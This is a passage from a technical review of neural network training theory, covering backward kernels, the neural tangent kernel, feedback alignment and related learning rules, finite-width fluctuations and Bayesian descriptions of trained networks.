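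Bhandarkar and Hanin checked their formula on networks with ten hidden layers of 100 to 5,000 units, averaging over 50 random initializations. They trained on ten inputs of dimension 30 with a step size of 0.5. At large width, both the form of the change and its strength in each layer matched the prediction.

### The first correction to the lazy limit

The one-step calculation also helps to explain why, over longer training at small γ₀, the relative change in the NTK is of order γ₀²L.

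Take uncorrelated inputs again, and let v be the error along the target added up over the training time so far. Adding the strengths over all layers gives L(L + 1)²(L + 2)/12 for each of the two kernels. In continuous training the gradients also change along the way, which doubles the total. The NTK along the target is then

K = (L + 1) + L(L + 1)²(L + 2)γ₀²v²/3 + …

With independent backward weights, the same calculation gives (L + 1) + 2L(L + 1)γ₀²v² + ….

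A deeper network also learns faster, because its NTK starts at L + 1. By the end of training v is only about y/(L + 1). The relative change in the NTK is then

- L(L + 2)γ₀²y²/(3(L + 1)) with shared weights, which is about Lγ₀²y²/3 in a deep network;
- 2Lγ₀²y²/(L + 1)² with independent weights, which falls towards zero with depth.

For one hidden layer, both equal 0.5γ₀²y². For ten, they are 3.6γ₀²y² and 0.17γ₀²y². In this setting, a deep network leaves the lazy regime sooner than a shallow one only because its forward and backward passes share weights.

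These expressions were also calculated for this report. For uncorrelated inputs, the explicit formula in Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2022 paper reduces to the one for independent weights, so it appears to omit the response functions. Their stated order, γ₀²L, agrees with the full calculation at the end of training.

The expansion is reliable only when feature learning is weak. In the network with one hidden layer, the first correction gives a growth factor for G of 1 + γ₀²y²/2. At γ₀y = 0.5 this is 1.125, close to the exact 1.118, but at γ₀y = 2 it is 3, compared with the exact 2.24. Bordelon and Pehlevan note that the corresponding series for the learning time converges only for γ₀ below 1/y. They also note that at large γ₀ the network learns in a time of order 1/γ₀, which an expansion around the lazy limit does not capture.

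### Matrix equations for the whole of training

Deeper linear networks have no such simple formula for the whole of training, but their kernels obey a closed set of matrix equations. Collect the pre-activations of a typical unit for all inputs and times into one long vector h, and its gradients at all times into a vector g. The general training equations become

h = u + γ₀Cg,  g = r + γ₀Dh,

where u and r are the Gaussian inputs from the initial weights. The matrix C contains the feature kernel and response function A of the layer below, weighted by the errors where the general equations require it. The matrix D contains the backward kernel of the layer above and the response function B in the same way. Both describe effects of earlier times on later ones.

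Because these equations are linear, substituting the second into the first gives

h = (I − γ₀²CD)⁻¹(u + γ₀Cr).

Since u and r are independent and have known covariances, the covariance of h follows directly:

Φˡ = M[Φˡ⁻¹ + γ₀²C Gˡ⁺¹Cᵀ]Mᵀ,  M = (I − γ₀²CD)⁻¹.

The first term in the brackets passes on the features of the layer below, and the second turns gradients into features. The matrix M accounts for repeated rounds of influence, in which features change gradients and those gradients change the features again. The backward kernel obeys the mirror image:

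Gˡ = M′[Gˡ⁺¹ + γ₀²D Φˡ⁻¹Dᵀ]M′ᵀ,  M′ = (I − γ₀²DC)⁻¹.

The response functions are A = MC for the layer itself and B = M′D for the layer below. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve these equations by repeated updates, as in the general case, but they usually need only 5 to 10 rounds and no random sampling.

The equations hold for any inputs and targets, whereas many earlier solutions for deep linear networks required uncorrelated inputs or specially matched initial weights. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the kernels change only along the target. The matrices then have one row per time step instead of one per input and time step, so their size doesn't grow with the number of training inputs.

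Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the solutions with trained networks of several depths. For five hidden layers of 1,000 units and 20 inputs, the predicted feature kernels matched those at the end of training. At equal γ₀, deeper networks changed their feature kernels more, as the first correction also predicts.

### When the learned features improve prediction

A feature kernel that has moved towards the training targets does not necessarily predict new targets better, because the training targets contain noise. Bhandarkar and Hanin tested this by taking one layer's kernel after one training step and using it in kernel ridge regression, which is kernel regression with a penalty λ that shrinks the predictions.

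They found that the learned kernel multiplies every prediction of the original kernel by the same factor c, which is at least 1, because the step adds only one new component, built from the same targets that the regression then fits. Without a penalty, c is 1 and the step makes no difference. With a penalty, ridge regression shrinks the prediction most along directions in which the inputs vary little, and c then enlarges it equally along all directions. If the penalty is small and the step is strong enough, this restores the prediction along the directions in which the inputs vary most, but leaves it shrunk along those in which they vary little. The average prediction becomes more accurate, but predictions also become more sensitive to noise in the training set.

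For inputs of high dimension D, the size of the effect depends on the combination

k = η²ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/(6D).

The benefit is close to zero when k is close to zero. With D = 1,000, reaching k = 1 requires a learning rate of about 32 in the first layer but only 1.6 in the tenth. With independent backward weights, the tenth layer would need a learning rate of 10.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin gave the inputs variance 1 in every direction except one, in which the variance is 1 + s. The target is a linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ², and ρ measures how well the special direction aligns with this function, from 0 for no alignment to 1 for perfect alignment. The number of training inputs is a fraction ψ < 1 of the dimension. They proved that, with the best choice of λ and k, one step beats every regression with the original kernel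 if

(1 + sψ)²/(s(1 + s)(1 − ψ)²) < ρ²/σ² < (1 + sψ)³/(s(1 + s)(1 − ψ)³).

For ψ = 0.2, s = 10 and σ² = 1, the condition holds for alignments between about 0.36 and 0.69. As s grows, the lower limit on ρ²/σ² falls to ψ²/(1 − ψ)², which is 0.0625 in this example, and the upper limit disappears. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learned features can also help outside this range.

One step cannot help if the inputs are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in all directions (s = 0), or if the special direction is unrelated to the target (ρ = 0). In these cases, if the targets are noisy, the best predictor is the original kernel with a penalty of λ = σ², and any feature learning makes the result worse. Simulations with up to 5,000 input dimensions agreed with the predicted error curves.

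The negative result for isotropic inputs is partly due to linearity. As Bhandarkar and Hanin point out, Jimmy Ba and colleagues found in 2022 that one step can improve prediction on isotropic inputs in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. The linear result also covers only a single step, and it is still unknown whether it predicts the outcome of longer training.

### Random data and limited width

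The equations of 2022 describe one fixed training set in a network much wider than the number of training inputs. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, removed both restrictions for linear networks. They average over random training sets as well as random weights, and let the number of training inputs P, the input dimension D and the width N grow together while the ratios α = P/D and ν = N/D stay fixed.

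Because the network is linear, the gradient vector of a layer is the same for every input, so a weight update depends on the training set only through an average of the activations weighted by each input's error. The theory can therefore track one forward vector per layer and training step instead of one for every training input. The equations for h and g keep their form, with correlation functions in place of Φ and G, and response functions for the shared weights.

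The lowest response function A⁰ is no longer zero, which adds a new term proportional to 1/(νγ₀) to the first layer's signal. The term arises because the averaged forward vector starts from the current errors, which depend on the network's overall linear function. That function contains the first weight matrix multiplied by the gradients above it, and the same matrix then acts on the result in the forward pass. The term vanishes only when the network is much wider than the input dimension. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that it slows training.

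For targets without noise, the test loss splits into three parts:

- the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of many networks with different initial weights and training sets;
- a variance from limited width, proportional to 1/(νγ₀²) and to the first layer's backward kernel;
- a variance from limited data, proportional to 1/α and to the training errors.

The second part makes the test loss depend directly on the backward kernel. Before training, when G is 1, this part equals 1/(νγ₀²), the average square of the network's random initial output. With γ₀ = 1 and a width four times the input dimension, it adds 0.25 to the loss. For comparison, always predicting zero would give a loss of 1.

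The theory also explains how width affects the best learning rate. If γ₀ stays fixed, as in μP, wider networks learn faster and the best learning rate hardly changes with width, so practitioners can tune it on a small network and use it for a large one. If γ₀ shrinks like 1/√ν, as in the scaling that leads to a fixed NTK, the best learning rate increases with width, and at a given learning rate a wider network can learn more slowly. Simulations showed both patterns.

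When a network is trained on the same limited set of inputs at every step, the gap between training and test loss grows, and training for too long can increase the test loss. With fresh data at every step, small batches slow learning but leave no permanent error, provided that training is stable. The same approach covers residual networks.

Real data often have a few strong directions and many weak ones. To model this, Bordelon and Pehlevan let the variances of the input directions and their contributions to the target fall off as power laws. In the lazy regime, the test loss then falls with training time as t^(−b), where a smaller b means a harder task. With feature learning, the loss of very wide networks falls as t^(−2b/(1 + b)) if b is below 1, and at the lazy rate otherwise. For b = 0.5, the exponent improves from 0.5 to 0.67, so reducing the loss tenfold takes about 32 times as many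 steps instead of 100. Earlier work had derived this improvement for one hidden layer. The 2025 theory, which is approximate for such data, gives the same exponents for deeper linear networks, and simulations with four hidden layers matched them.

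## Training with a backward pass that is not the true gradient, 2022

In gradient descent, the backpropagated gradients set the direction in which the hidden weights move and determine how much each movement changes the output. A learning rule that moves the weights along some other signal separates these two roles, and so tests what the backward kernel contributes to learning. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, extended their infinite-width theory to several such rules.

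Most of these rules came from research on the brain. Backpropagation needs the transpose of the current forward weights at every step, and neuroscientists doubt that a brain could keep two separate sets of connections identical. Unlike the gradient independence assumption, which simplifies a calculation about ordinary networks, these rules change how the network is trained.

### The rules and their backward signals

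Every rule below trains the readout weights with their true gradient. In the hidden layers, a pseudo-gradient g̃ takes the place of g in the weight updates:

dWˡ/dt = (γ₀/√N) Σ Δ(x′) g̃ˡ⁺¹(x′) φ(hˡ(x′))ᵀ.

| Rule | Signal g̃ˡ |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | φ′(hˡ)·(Wˡ)ᵀgˡ⁺¹/√N |
| Feedback alignment | φ′(hˡ)·(Vˡ)ᵀg̃ˡ⁺¹/√N, with V random and fixed |
| Direct feedback alignment | φ′(hˡ)·bˡ, with b random and fixed |
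| Gated linear network | φ′(mˡ)·(Wˡ)ᵀg̃ˡ⁺¹/√N, with m fixed for each input |
| Error-modulated Hebbian rule | Δφ(hˡ) |

Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2016, sends the error backward layer by layer through fixed random matrices. Bordelon and Pehlevan let these matrices have a correlation ρ with the initial forward weights, where ρ = 0 is the standard version. Direct feedback alignment, which Arild Nøkland proposed in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2016), sends the output error straight to each hidden layer through that layer's own random weights. If the network has a single output, each layer's random weights form one vector b.

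A gated linear network changes the forward pass instead. It replaces the activation φ(h) with φ′(m)·h, where m is a random, untrained linear function of the input. With ReLU, m determines which units are active for each input. The backward signal is the exact gradient of this network, so the comparison shows what happens when the gradient is correct but the slopes φ′(m) cannot change during training.

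Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between units that are active together. Without regularization, the classic rule keeps changing the weights after the network has learned the task. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore weight each input's update by its squared error, so that learning stops when the error reaches zero.

### The mixed kernel G̃

A hidden weight now moves in proportion to an entry of g̃, but its effect on the output is still proportional to an entry of the true gradient g. The calculation that gave the NTK as a sum of products therefore yields one factor of each kind:

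G̃ˡ(x, x′) = gˡ(x)ᵀg̃ˡ(x′)/N,

df(x)/dt = Σ K(x, x′)Δ(x′),  K(x, x′) = Σₗ G̃ˡ⁺¹(x, x′)Φˡ(x, x′),

with G̃ᴸ⁺¹ = 1. Unlike G, the mixed kernel need not be symmetric in the two inputs. Where it is zero, the weights below that layer can move without any immediate effect on the output.

The hidden updates still change the features. A layer's pre-activations move along g̃, so after one step the inner products of the new features contain g̃ᵀg̃/N instead of the G that appears under gradient descent. Two kernels therefore fill the roles that G has in gradient descent, with g̃ᵀg̃/N shaping the features and G̃ determining how much the hidden updates help the output.

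### Why G̃ starts near zero

Under standard feedback alignment, g and g̃ reach a hidden layer through unrelated random weights. Their inner product averages to zero, with fluctuations that vanish as the width grows. If the forward and backward weights have correlation ρ, each layer on the way down keeps a fraction ρ of the overlap:

G̃ˡ = ρ Φ̇ˡ G̃ˡ⁺¹,  so  G̃ˡ = ρ^(L+1−l) Gˡ.

With ρ = 0.5 and three hidden layers, the first-layer weights contribute an eighth as much to K as under gradient descent, while the readout weights contribute the full amount. Suppressing the lower layers' contributions also makes the kernel less selective. For the earlier pair of inputs to a three-layer ReLU network, a small step on one input changes the output on the other 43% as much as the output on the first when ρ = 1, 58% as much when ρ = 0.5, and 74% as much when ρ = 0. The percentage rises because the suppressed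 terms best distinguish the two inputs. In a gated linear network of the same depth, it is 15%, because every set of weights contributes the same product of gate overlaps.

In the lazy regime, these starting values do not change during training, so feedback alignment with ρ = 0, direct feedback alignment and the Hebbian rule all learn exactly as if only the readout weights were trained. With ρ = 1, feedback alignment has the same kernel as gradient descent. Akhilan Boopathy and Ila Fiete had already studied this case in *How to Train Your Wide Neural Network Without Backprop* (2021), setting the fixed feedback weights equal to the initial forward weights. At infinite width in the lazy regime, keeping the feedback weights fixed introduces no error.

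### How the true gradient comes to match the feedback

Outside the lazy regime, G̃ can grow. The linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs shows how. Let b be the fixed feedback vector, v the error along the target added up over training so far, and a = γ₀v. As before, h_y is the combination of pre-activations along the target. The rule moves it along b, while the readout weights w learn from h_y:

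h_y = h_y(0) + ab,  w = w(0) + a h_y(0) + (a²/2)b.

The readout weights acquire a component along b because the features they learn from contain one. Since w is the true gradient of the hidden layer, the gradient turns toward the feedback signal, although the feedback never changes. Taking inner products gives

Φ_y = 1 + a²,  G̃ = ρ + a²/2,  γ₀f = (1 + ρ)a + a³/2.

Training ends when f equals the target y. The final kernels depend on ρ and on the product γ₀y:

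| Rule | Φ_y, γ₀y = 1 | G̃, γ₀y = 1 | Φ_y, γ₀y = 10 | G̃, γ₀y = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.41 | 1.41 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| Feedback alignment, ρ = 0 | 1.59 | 0.30 | 7.10 | 3.05 |
| Feedback alignment, ρ = 1 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 5.97 | 3.49 |

A higher ρ always produces a larger final G̃ but less change in the features, which Bordelon and Pehlevan call counterintuitive. This happens because hidden updates barely change the output when G̃ is small, so the error lasts longer and keeps moving the features along b. For γ₀y below about 2.8, standard feedback alignment changes the features more than gradient descent does. At large γ₀, gradient descent changes them more, because the change grows like γ₀ under gradient descent and only like γ₀^(2/3) under feedback alignment.

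In deeper linear networks, the correlation ρ also controls how feature changes accumulate across layers. Applying the product of the initial forward matrix and its feedback matrix to a vector gives ρ times that vector, plus noise. After one step, the strength of the new component in the fourth layer's feature kernel is 4 for ρ = 0, 9.8 for ρ = 0.5 and 30 for ρ = 1. The values for ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 match those found earlier for independent and shared backward weights. The independent calculation of the features is therefore correct for a real training method, standard feedback alignment.

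The growth of G̃ in the lower layers, however, depends on weight sharing. The true gradient still passes through the transposes of the forward weights. When the readout weights learn from the top layer's activations, these transposes map the learned part back to approximately the lower layer's own activations, which already contain that layer's g̃. With ρ = 0, G̃ therefore starts to grow at the same rate in every hidden layer. Without the response function B, which describes this effect, G̃ would start to grow in the lower layers only after it had grown in the layers above.

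Under the Hebbian rule, by contrast, the mixed kernel for uncorrelated inputs is γ₀fΔ for each input. It is zero at the start of training, when the output f is zero, and at the end, when the error Δ is zero. The update contains the squared error, so it is the same for targets of 1 and −1. The feature kernel grows in overall size but does not align with the task, and most of the useful learning happens in the readout.

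### Theory and trained networks

Bordelon and Pehlevan compared four learning rules in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, trained at γ₀ = 2 on ten random inputs of dimension 50. The rules were gradient descent, feedback alignment with ρ = 0, a gated linear network and the Hebbian rule. The theory accurately predicted the loss curves and the final Φ and G̃ for each rule. These final kernels differ substantially between rules, though the paper shows them only as color maps, without numerical values.

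Under feedback alignment, G̃ rose from zero to a clearly positive value. K's similarity to the pattern of the targets started lower than under any other rule but ended higher than under gradient descent.

The distribution of the trained pre-activations also matched the theory. It was clearly non-Gaussian for gradient descent and feedback alignment, and close to Gaussian for the gated linear network. The non-Gaussian shape arises because the slope φ′(h) depends on h. In a gated network the slope is φ′(m), which training cannot change, so h remains Gaussian for given gates. A network can therefore learn features while its pre-activations stay nearly Gaussian.

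A second experiment used direct feedback alignment in a tanh network with three hidden layers of 4,000 units. With larger γ₀, the loss fell faster, and the gradients became more similar to the pseudo-gradients. The top layer's feature kernel came to consist almost entirely of one component, aligned with the targets. The squared error of the theory's prediction for K shrank in proportion to 1/N.

These results show that hidden layers can learn features suited to the task without receiving the true gradient. A fixed random signal is enough if it carries the sign of the error and the network can adapt to it. The results do not show whether such features predict well on new data, a question Bordelon and Pehlevan left for later work. They also implemented the theory only for fully connected networks. *Local Loss Optimization in the Infinite Width* (Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida, 2024) extended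 μP to predictive coding and target propagation, two other alternatives to backpropagation that train each layer on a local target.

### Larger networks, 2025 and 2026

On difficult image tasks, plain feedback alignment performs far worse than backpropagation, and several studies from 2026 examine why. In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the similarity between pseudo-gradients and true gradients rose early and then stalled. The effective number of directions among the updates of 100 training steps was close to 100 for backpropagation but fell to 12 for feedback alignment.

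To test whether narrow weight updates cause feedback alignment to fail, the researchers used Muon, an optimizer that gives all directions within an update equal strength. Muon raised the accuracy of feedback alignment from 58.3% to 69.8% in a network with four convolutional layers. Keeping only the strongest directions removed much of the gain, and adding random noise to the updates did not reproduce it. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Muon and batch normalization together raised AlexNet's accuracy with feedback alignment from 0.1% to 20.2%. Backpropagation with both reached 56.6%, so narrow updates are at most part of the problem.

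*What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (Hao, Wan and Zhai, 2026) tested whether the trained hidden layers help at all by comparing residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a control whose residual blocks kept their random initial weights.

| Training of the residual blocks | Test accuracy | Average cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 60.7% | about 1 |
| None (random blocks) | 34.9% | |
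| Feedback alignment | 34.5% | 0.48 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 29.7% | 0.19 |

Neither alternative beat the random blocks, although both had pseudo-gradients that agreed partly with the true gradient. The lazy theory, which assumes fixed features, also predicts no benefit from the hidden layers, but the features here changed greatly. In a related network with four blocks, direct feedback alignment increased the size of the top activations from about 10² to 10⁸. The true gradient became so small that its measured direction was mostly rounding error.

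Even where the measurement was sound, agreement with the gradient was a poor guide to performance. After Hao and colleagues added a penalty on the size of each block's output, one method had a cosine of 0.68 with the gradient in the deep layers and an accuracy of 36.0%, while another had a cosine of 0.32 and reached 45.3%. A positive G̃ means that the next small step helps the output, but it does not guarantee that many such steps build useful features.

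According to Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, the main weakness of direct feedback alignment is that a fixed matrix cannot represent the layers above, because their derivatives depend on the input and change during training. Lin and colleagues gave each hidden layer a small auxiliary network, trained it to predict the targets from that layer's activations, and used its derivatives as the feedback. For a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 27.2% with fixed linear feedback, 36.4% with learnable linear feedback, 40.1% with fixed nonlinear feedback, and 55.4% with learnable nonlinear feedback, compared with 68.0% for backpropagation.

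On ImageNet, a small vision transformer reached 66.3% accuracy with the learned nonlinear feedback, compared with 0.7% with direct feedback alignment and 73.6% with backpropagation. The transformer had three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside each, so most layers still received exact derivatives within their own module.

Other methods keep the feedback weights close to the forward weights without copying them exactly. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes a variant that uses only the signs of the forward weights and approaches backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists a 2024 result by Li and Benna for product feedback alignment, which avoids explicit weight symmetry. An 18-layer residual network reached 68.5% accuracy on ImageNet with this method and 69.7% with backpropagation. The method had no reported results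 for larger networks.

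## Finite width and Bayesian networks, 2018 to 2026

The backward kernel G is the same for every random initialization at infinite width, but at finite width it is an average over a limited number of units, so it varies between initializations. This variation grows as gradients pass through more layers. Under the standard output scale (γ = 1), the kernels stay constant during training at infinite width but can change at finite width. The change is large when the number of training examples P is comparable to the width N. Much of the theory for that case describes trained networks by a probability distribution over their weights instead of modeling gradient descent.

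### Gradient noise and the sum of inverse widths

Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, calculated how much gradients vary in random ReLU networks with the critical weight variance of 2/n. Let Z be the derivative of one output with respect to one of the n₀ input values. The average of Z² is exactly 1/n₀ at any width and depth. The average of Z⁴, however, grows exponentially with

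β = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_L,

the sum of the inverse widths of the hidden layers. If all layers have width N, this is L/N.

With Gaussian weights, the growth is easy to follow layer by layer. On the way down through a layer of N units, the squared length of the gradient vector changes by the factor

(2/N) Σ bᵢξᵢ²,

where bᵢ is 1 if unit i is active and 0 otherwise, and ξᵢ is a standard Gaussian number. This factor has mean 1 and variance 5/N. After L layers, the average of G(x, x) is still 1, but the average of its square is (1 + 5/N)ᴸ, or roughly e^(5L/N).

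For 50 hidden layers of 100 units, β is 0.5 and the average square of G in the first layer is 1.05⁵⁰ = 11.5, so the standard deviation of G is 3.2 times its mean. The median is only about 0.3, and a few initializations with very large gradients raise the mean to 1. With 1,000 units per layer, the standard deviation falls to about half the mean. For the narrower network, Hanin's general bounds, which also cover other weight distributions, place the average of Z⁴ between 2.6/n₀² and about 146,000/n₀². The layer-by-layer calculation gives 69/n₀².

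For a single input to a random ReLU network, Hanin's exact formula implies that assuming gradient independence gives the correct even moments of the gradient at any width. The formula contains only the moments of the weights and a factor of ½ for each unit along a path through the network, and a backward pass with independent weights would give the same formula. This is because reversing the sign of every weight and bias that feeds a unit turns an active unit into an inactive one, but leaves any product of an even number of those weights unchanged. This symmetry argument does not extend to pairs of inputs.

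A learning rate that suits one initialization can be far too large for another. Choosing the rate separately for each initialization does not solve the problem, because the squared derivatives within a single network also vary more as β grows, as Hanin showed. For a fixed number of units, β is smallest when all layers have the same width. Alternating widths of 50 and 150 in the 50-layer example would raise β from 0.5 to 0.67. Hanin and David Rolnick found in an experiment on MNIST that β was a good predictor of how many passes through the data a network needed to reach 20% accuracy.

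### Expansions in which the kernels move by L/N

The standard output scale corresponds to γ₀ = 1/√N. The relative change in the NTK, which is of order γ₀²L at small γ₀, is then of order L/N. Several groups calculated this change between 2019 and 2021. Jiaoyang Huang and Horng-Tzer Yau, and separately Ethan Dyer and Guy Gur-Ari, used a hierarchy of equations:

df(x)/dt = Σ K(x, x′)Δ(x′),

dK(x, x′)/dt = Σ K₃(x, x′, x″)Δ(x″),

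dK₃(x, x′, x″)/dt = Σ K₄(x, x′, x″, x‴)Δ(x‴),

and so on. The quantity K₃ measures how a training step on x″ changes the kernel between x and x′, and K₄ measures how a further step changes K₃. Later members of the hierarchy involve higher powers of 1/N. One can therefore treat K₄ as constant, solve the remaining equations, and obtain the first correction to a fixed kernel.

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin worked out finite-width corrections for deep networks and used the ratio of depth to width, L/N, as the main measure of how far a network is from its infinite-width limit. A first correction is enough for ten layers of 1,000 units, where the ratio is 0.01, but the expansion is no longer reliable for 50 layers of 100 units, where the ratio is 0.5.

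Under this scaling, making a network narrower increases both feature learning and random variation. According to Bordelon and Pehlevan, these competing effects explain why wider networks sometimes perform better and sometimes worse. They note that the higher members of the hierarchy depend on the particular initialization and that the hierarchy, like the expansion in γ₀, fails once features change substantially.

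### Fluctuations around a network that learns features

In 2023, Bordelon and Pehlevan studied finite-width networks by expanding only in 1/N with γ₀ fixed, which allowed feature learning of any strength. The integrand in the infinite-width theory's integral over kernels is approximately Gaussian near the stationary point of S, so each kernel has a variance of order 1/N.

The calculation accounts for two sources of error in each kernel. A kernel is an average over N units, so it is noisy even if all the other kernels are exact, and it is also affected by errors in the kernels used to compute it. Before training, errors in Φ pass to the layer above and errors in G to the layer below. This explains why noise in Φ built up toward the output and noise in G toward the input in the 2022 experiments.

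In a random linear network with weight variance 1, for example, each layer multiplies Φ(x, x) on the forward pass, and G on the backward pass, by an independent factor with mean 1 and variance 2/N. For ten hidden layers of 100 units, the variances of Φ(x, x) and G divided by their squared means are as follows.

| Hidden layer | Feature kernel Φ | Backward kernel G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
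| 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Each term of the NTK is a product Gˡ⁺¹Φˡ. The backward kernel Gˡ⁺¹ contributes L − l random factors from above the weights, and the feature kernel Φˡ contributes l from below. Every term therefore has L random factors and the same relative variance, 0.22. The noise comes mainly from the backward kernel for weights near the input and from the feature kernel for weights near the output.

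In the lazy regime, these kernel errors stay constant throughout training. For a single training example with target y and NTK K, a small kernel error δ changes the remaining training error ye^(−Kt) at time t by about −δtye^(−Kt). This change is largest at t = 1/K and then fades. A 10% error in the kernel therefore changes the output by at most about 3.7% of the target.

With feature learning, the training error also influences the kernels. If the NTK starts too small, the error lasts longer, the features move further, and the kernel catches up. In a linear network with one hidden layer and one training example, the NTK at the end of training is

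K_end = √(K₀² + 4γ₀²y²),

where K₀ is its random initial value, which is 2 on average. A small deviation in K₀ shrinks by the factor K₀/K_end. For γ₀y = 1 this factor is 0.71, so the variance of the kernel halves. For γ₀y = 10, the final kernel depends almost entirely on the target, and the standard deviation shrinks to a tenth.

Bordelon and Pehlevan observed the same reduction in 1,000 tanh networks with one hidden layer of 256 units. The variance of the NTK first rose and then fell, and networks with larger γ₀ ended with less variation in their predictions for a test input. They calculated that the noise from averaging over units increases with γ₀. The later reduction comes from the feedback between errors and kernels.

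The benefit of feature learning is less clear in deeper networks. In a linear network of depth four, stronger feature learning could raise the peak variance of the training error, and it widened the gap in noise between the layers' feature kernels. But the kernels grew more than their noise did, so their relative noise still fell.

The number of training inputs, P, also matters. In a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs, each of the P directions in output space contributes noise of order 1/N, so the total variance of the training error is of order P/N, and the first correction fails once P approaches N. Computing this correction for a general deep network is also impractical, because the matrix involved has on the order of P⁴T⁴ entries for T time steps, or about 10¹² for ten inputs and 100 steps.

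### Width and training speed on CIFAR-10

Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional ReLU networks of depth six on CIFAR-10, using eight initializations at each width. Wider networks still did better after the outputs were averaged over initializations, and they also learned faster. Averaging would have largely removed the performance gap if narrow networks differed from wide ones only through noise, so random variation is not the only difference between them.

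The researchers attributed this to a systematic shift in the average NTK at finite width. They fitted an exponential to the training loss of the averaged networks and found that its rate depended linearly on 1/N at large widths, as a first-order correction predicts. The relation began to deviate from linear below about 100 channels. After they rescaled time to compensate for the different rates, the training curves of all widths coincided.

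Wider networks also had less variable outputs at equal training accuracy. In networks with 64 channels, a larger γ₀ reduced this variability and changed the features, but hardly affected accuracy over the range tested.

### A Bayesian description of trained networks

Bayesian theories replace the course of training with a probability distribution over the network's weights. The prior is the distribution of the random initial weights. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior by giving more probability to weights whose outputs fit the training targets. Langevin training, which is gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise, samples from the posterior if it runs long enough.

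If P stays fixed while N grows under the standard output scale, the kernels keep their initial values under the posterior. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (Fischer, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where P and N grow in proportion. Let Cˡ⁺¹ = σ_w²Φˡ + σ_b² be the covariance of the pre-activations in layer l + 1 for all pairs of training inputs. The output covariance is Cᴸ⁺¹, and C¹ depends only on the inputs.

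The derivation weighs two influences on the kernels. Given the kernel of one layer, the next is an average over N units, so an unusual value has a probability of about e^(−Γ), where the cost Γ is proportional to N. The P training targets, on the other hand, favor output kernels under which they are likely. For targets y with noise of variance τ, their log-probability is

−½ yᵀ(Cᴸ⁺¹ + τI)⁻¹y − ½ log det(Cᴸ⁺¹ + τI).

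This term is of order P. When P is much smaller than N, Γ dominates and the kernels keep their usual values. When P and N are comparable, the most probable kernels depend on both Γ and this term.

To compute the penalty, Fischer and colleagues introduce a conjugate kernel C̃ for each layer, with one entry for each pair of inputs. Each entry measures how strongly the data pull on the corresponding entry of C. Maximizing the log-probability of the targets minus the total penalty gives three conditions.

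In the forward direction, each kernel follows from the one below:

Cˡ⁺¹(x, x′) = σ_w²⟨φ(hˡ(x)) φ(hˡ(x′))⟩ + σ_b².

This rule resembles the one for random networks, but the average is over a modified distribution, in which the Gaussian probability of a unit's pre-activations is multiplied by exp[(σ_w²/N) Σ C̃ˡ⁺¹(x, x′)φ(hˡ(x))φ(hˡ(x′))]. If C̃ is positive for a pair of inputs, units that respond similarly to both become more probable.

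At the output, the conjugate kernel compares the pattern of the targets with the output kernel:

C̃ᴸ⁺¹ = ½ M(yyᵀ − Cᴸ⁺¹ − τI)M,  M = (Cᴸ⁺¹ + τI)⁻¹.

The third condition passes C̃ down. A change in Cˡ alters the cost of the layer above, and at the most probable value this must balance the pull from below. The derivative of a Gaussian average with respect to a covariance is an average of derivatives, a result known as Price's theorem. For two different inputs and large N, this gives

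C̃ˡ(x, x′) = σ_w²⟨φ′(hˡ(x)) φ′(hˡ(x′))⟩ C̃ˡ⁺¹(x, x′).

Diagonal entries have an additional term involving φ″. The forward equation depends on C̃ from the layers above and the backward equation depends on C from the layers below, so one solves them together iteratively.

### How the conjugate kernel compares with G

The factor in the backward equation has the form of the derivative kernel Φ̇, which also carries G from layer to layer in a random network. To leading order, the two kernels are therefore proportional for each pair of different inputs:

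C̃ˡ(x, x′) = Gˡ(x, x′) C̃ᴸ⁺¹(x, x′).

For the earlier pair of inputs to a three-layer ReLU network, the conjugate kernel in the first layer is therefore 0.349 times its value at the output.

The two kernels start from different values at the output, however. G starts from 1 for every pair, whatever the targets. C̃ starts from the mismatch between target and output kernels, can have either sign, and vanishes if the two agree. Writing Δ for the difference between the targets and the average prediction, one can express its starting value as

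C̃ᴸ⁺¹ = ½(ΔΔᵀ/τ² − M).

The main part of C̃ˡ is thus G(x, x′)Δ(x)Δ(x′), up to a constant. The same product appeared between two feature kernels in the formula for the first step of gradient descent, but in the Bayesian theory it describes the end of training.

This theory also has no backward pass through the transposed weight matrices. The product of slopes comes from differentiating a forward average, so the derivation does not need the gradient independence assumption.

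A linear network with one hidden layer of N units shows why the ratio P/N matters. Suppose the P training inputs are uncorrelated, the weights have variance 1, the targets are 1 or −1, and the noise is negligible. To first order, the feature kernel between two different inputs changes from 0 to y(x)y(x′)/N. Each of these entries is tiny, but they all follow the pattern of the targets, so the kernel's strength along the target grows by a fraction of about P/N, or about 10% with 50 inputs and 500 units.

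### Feature learning in the Bayesian posterior

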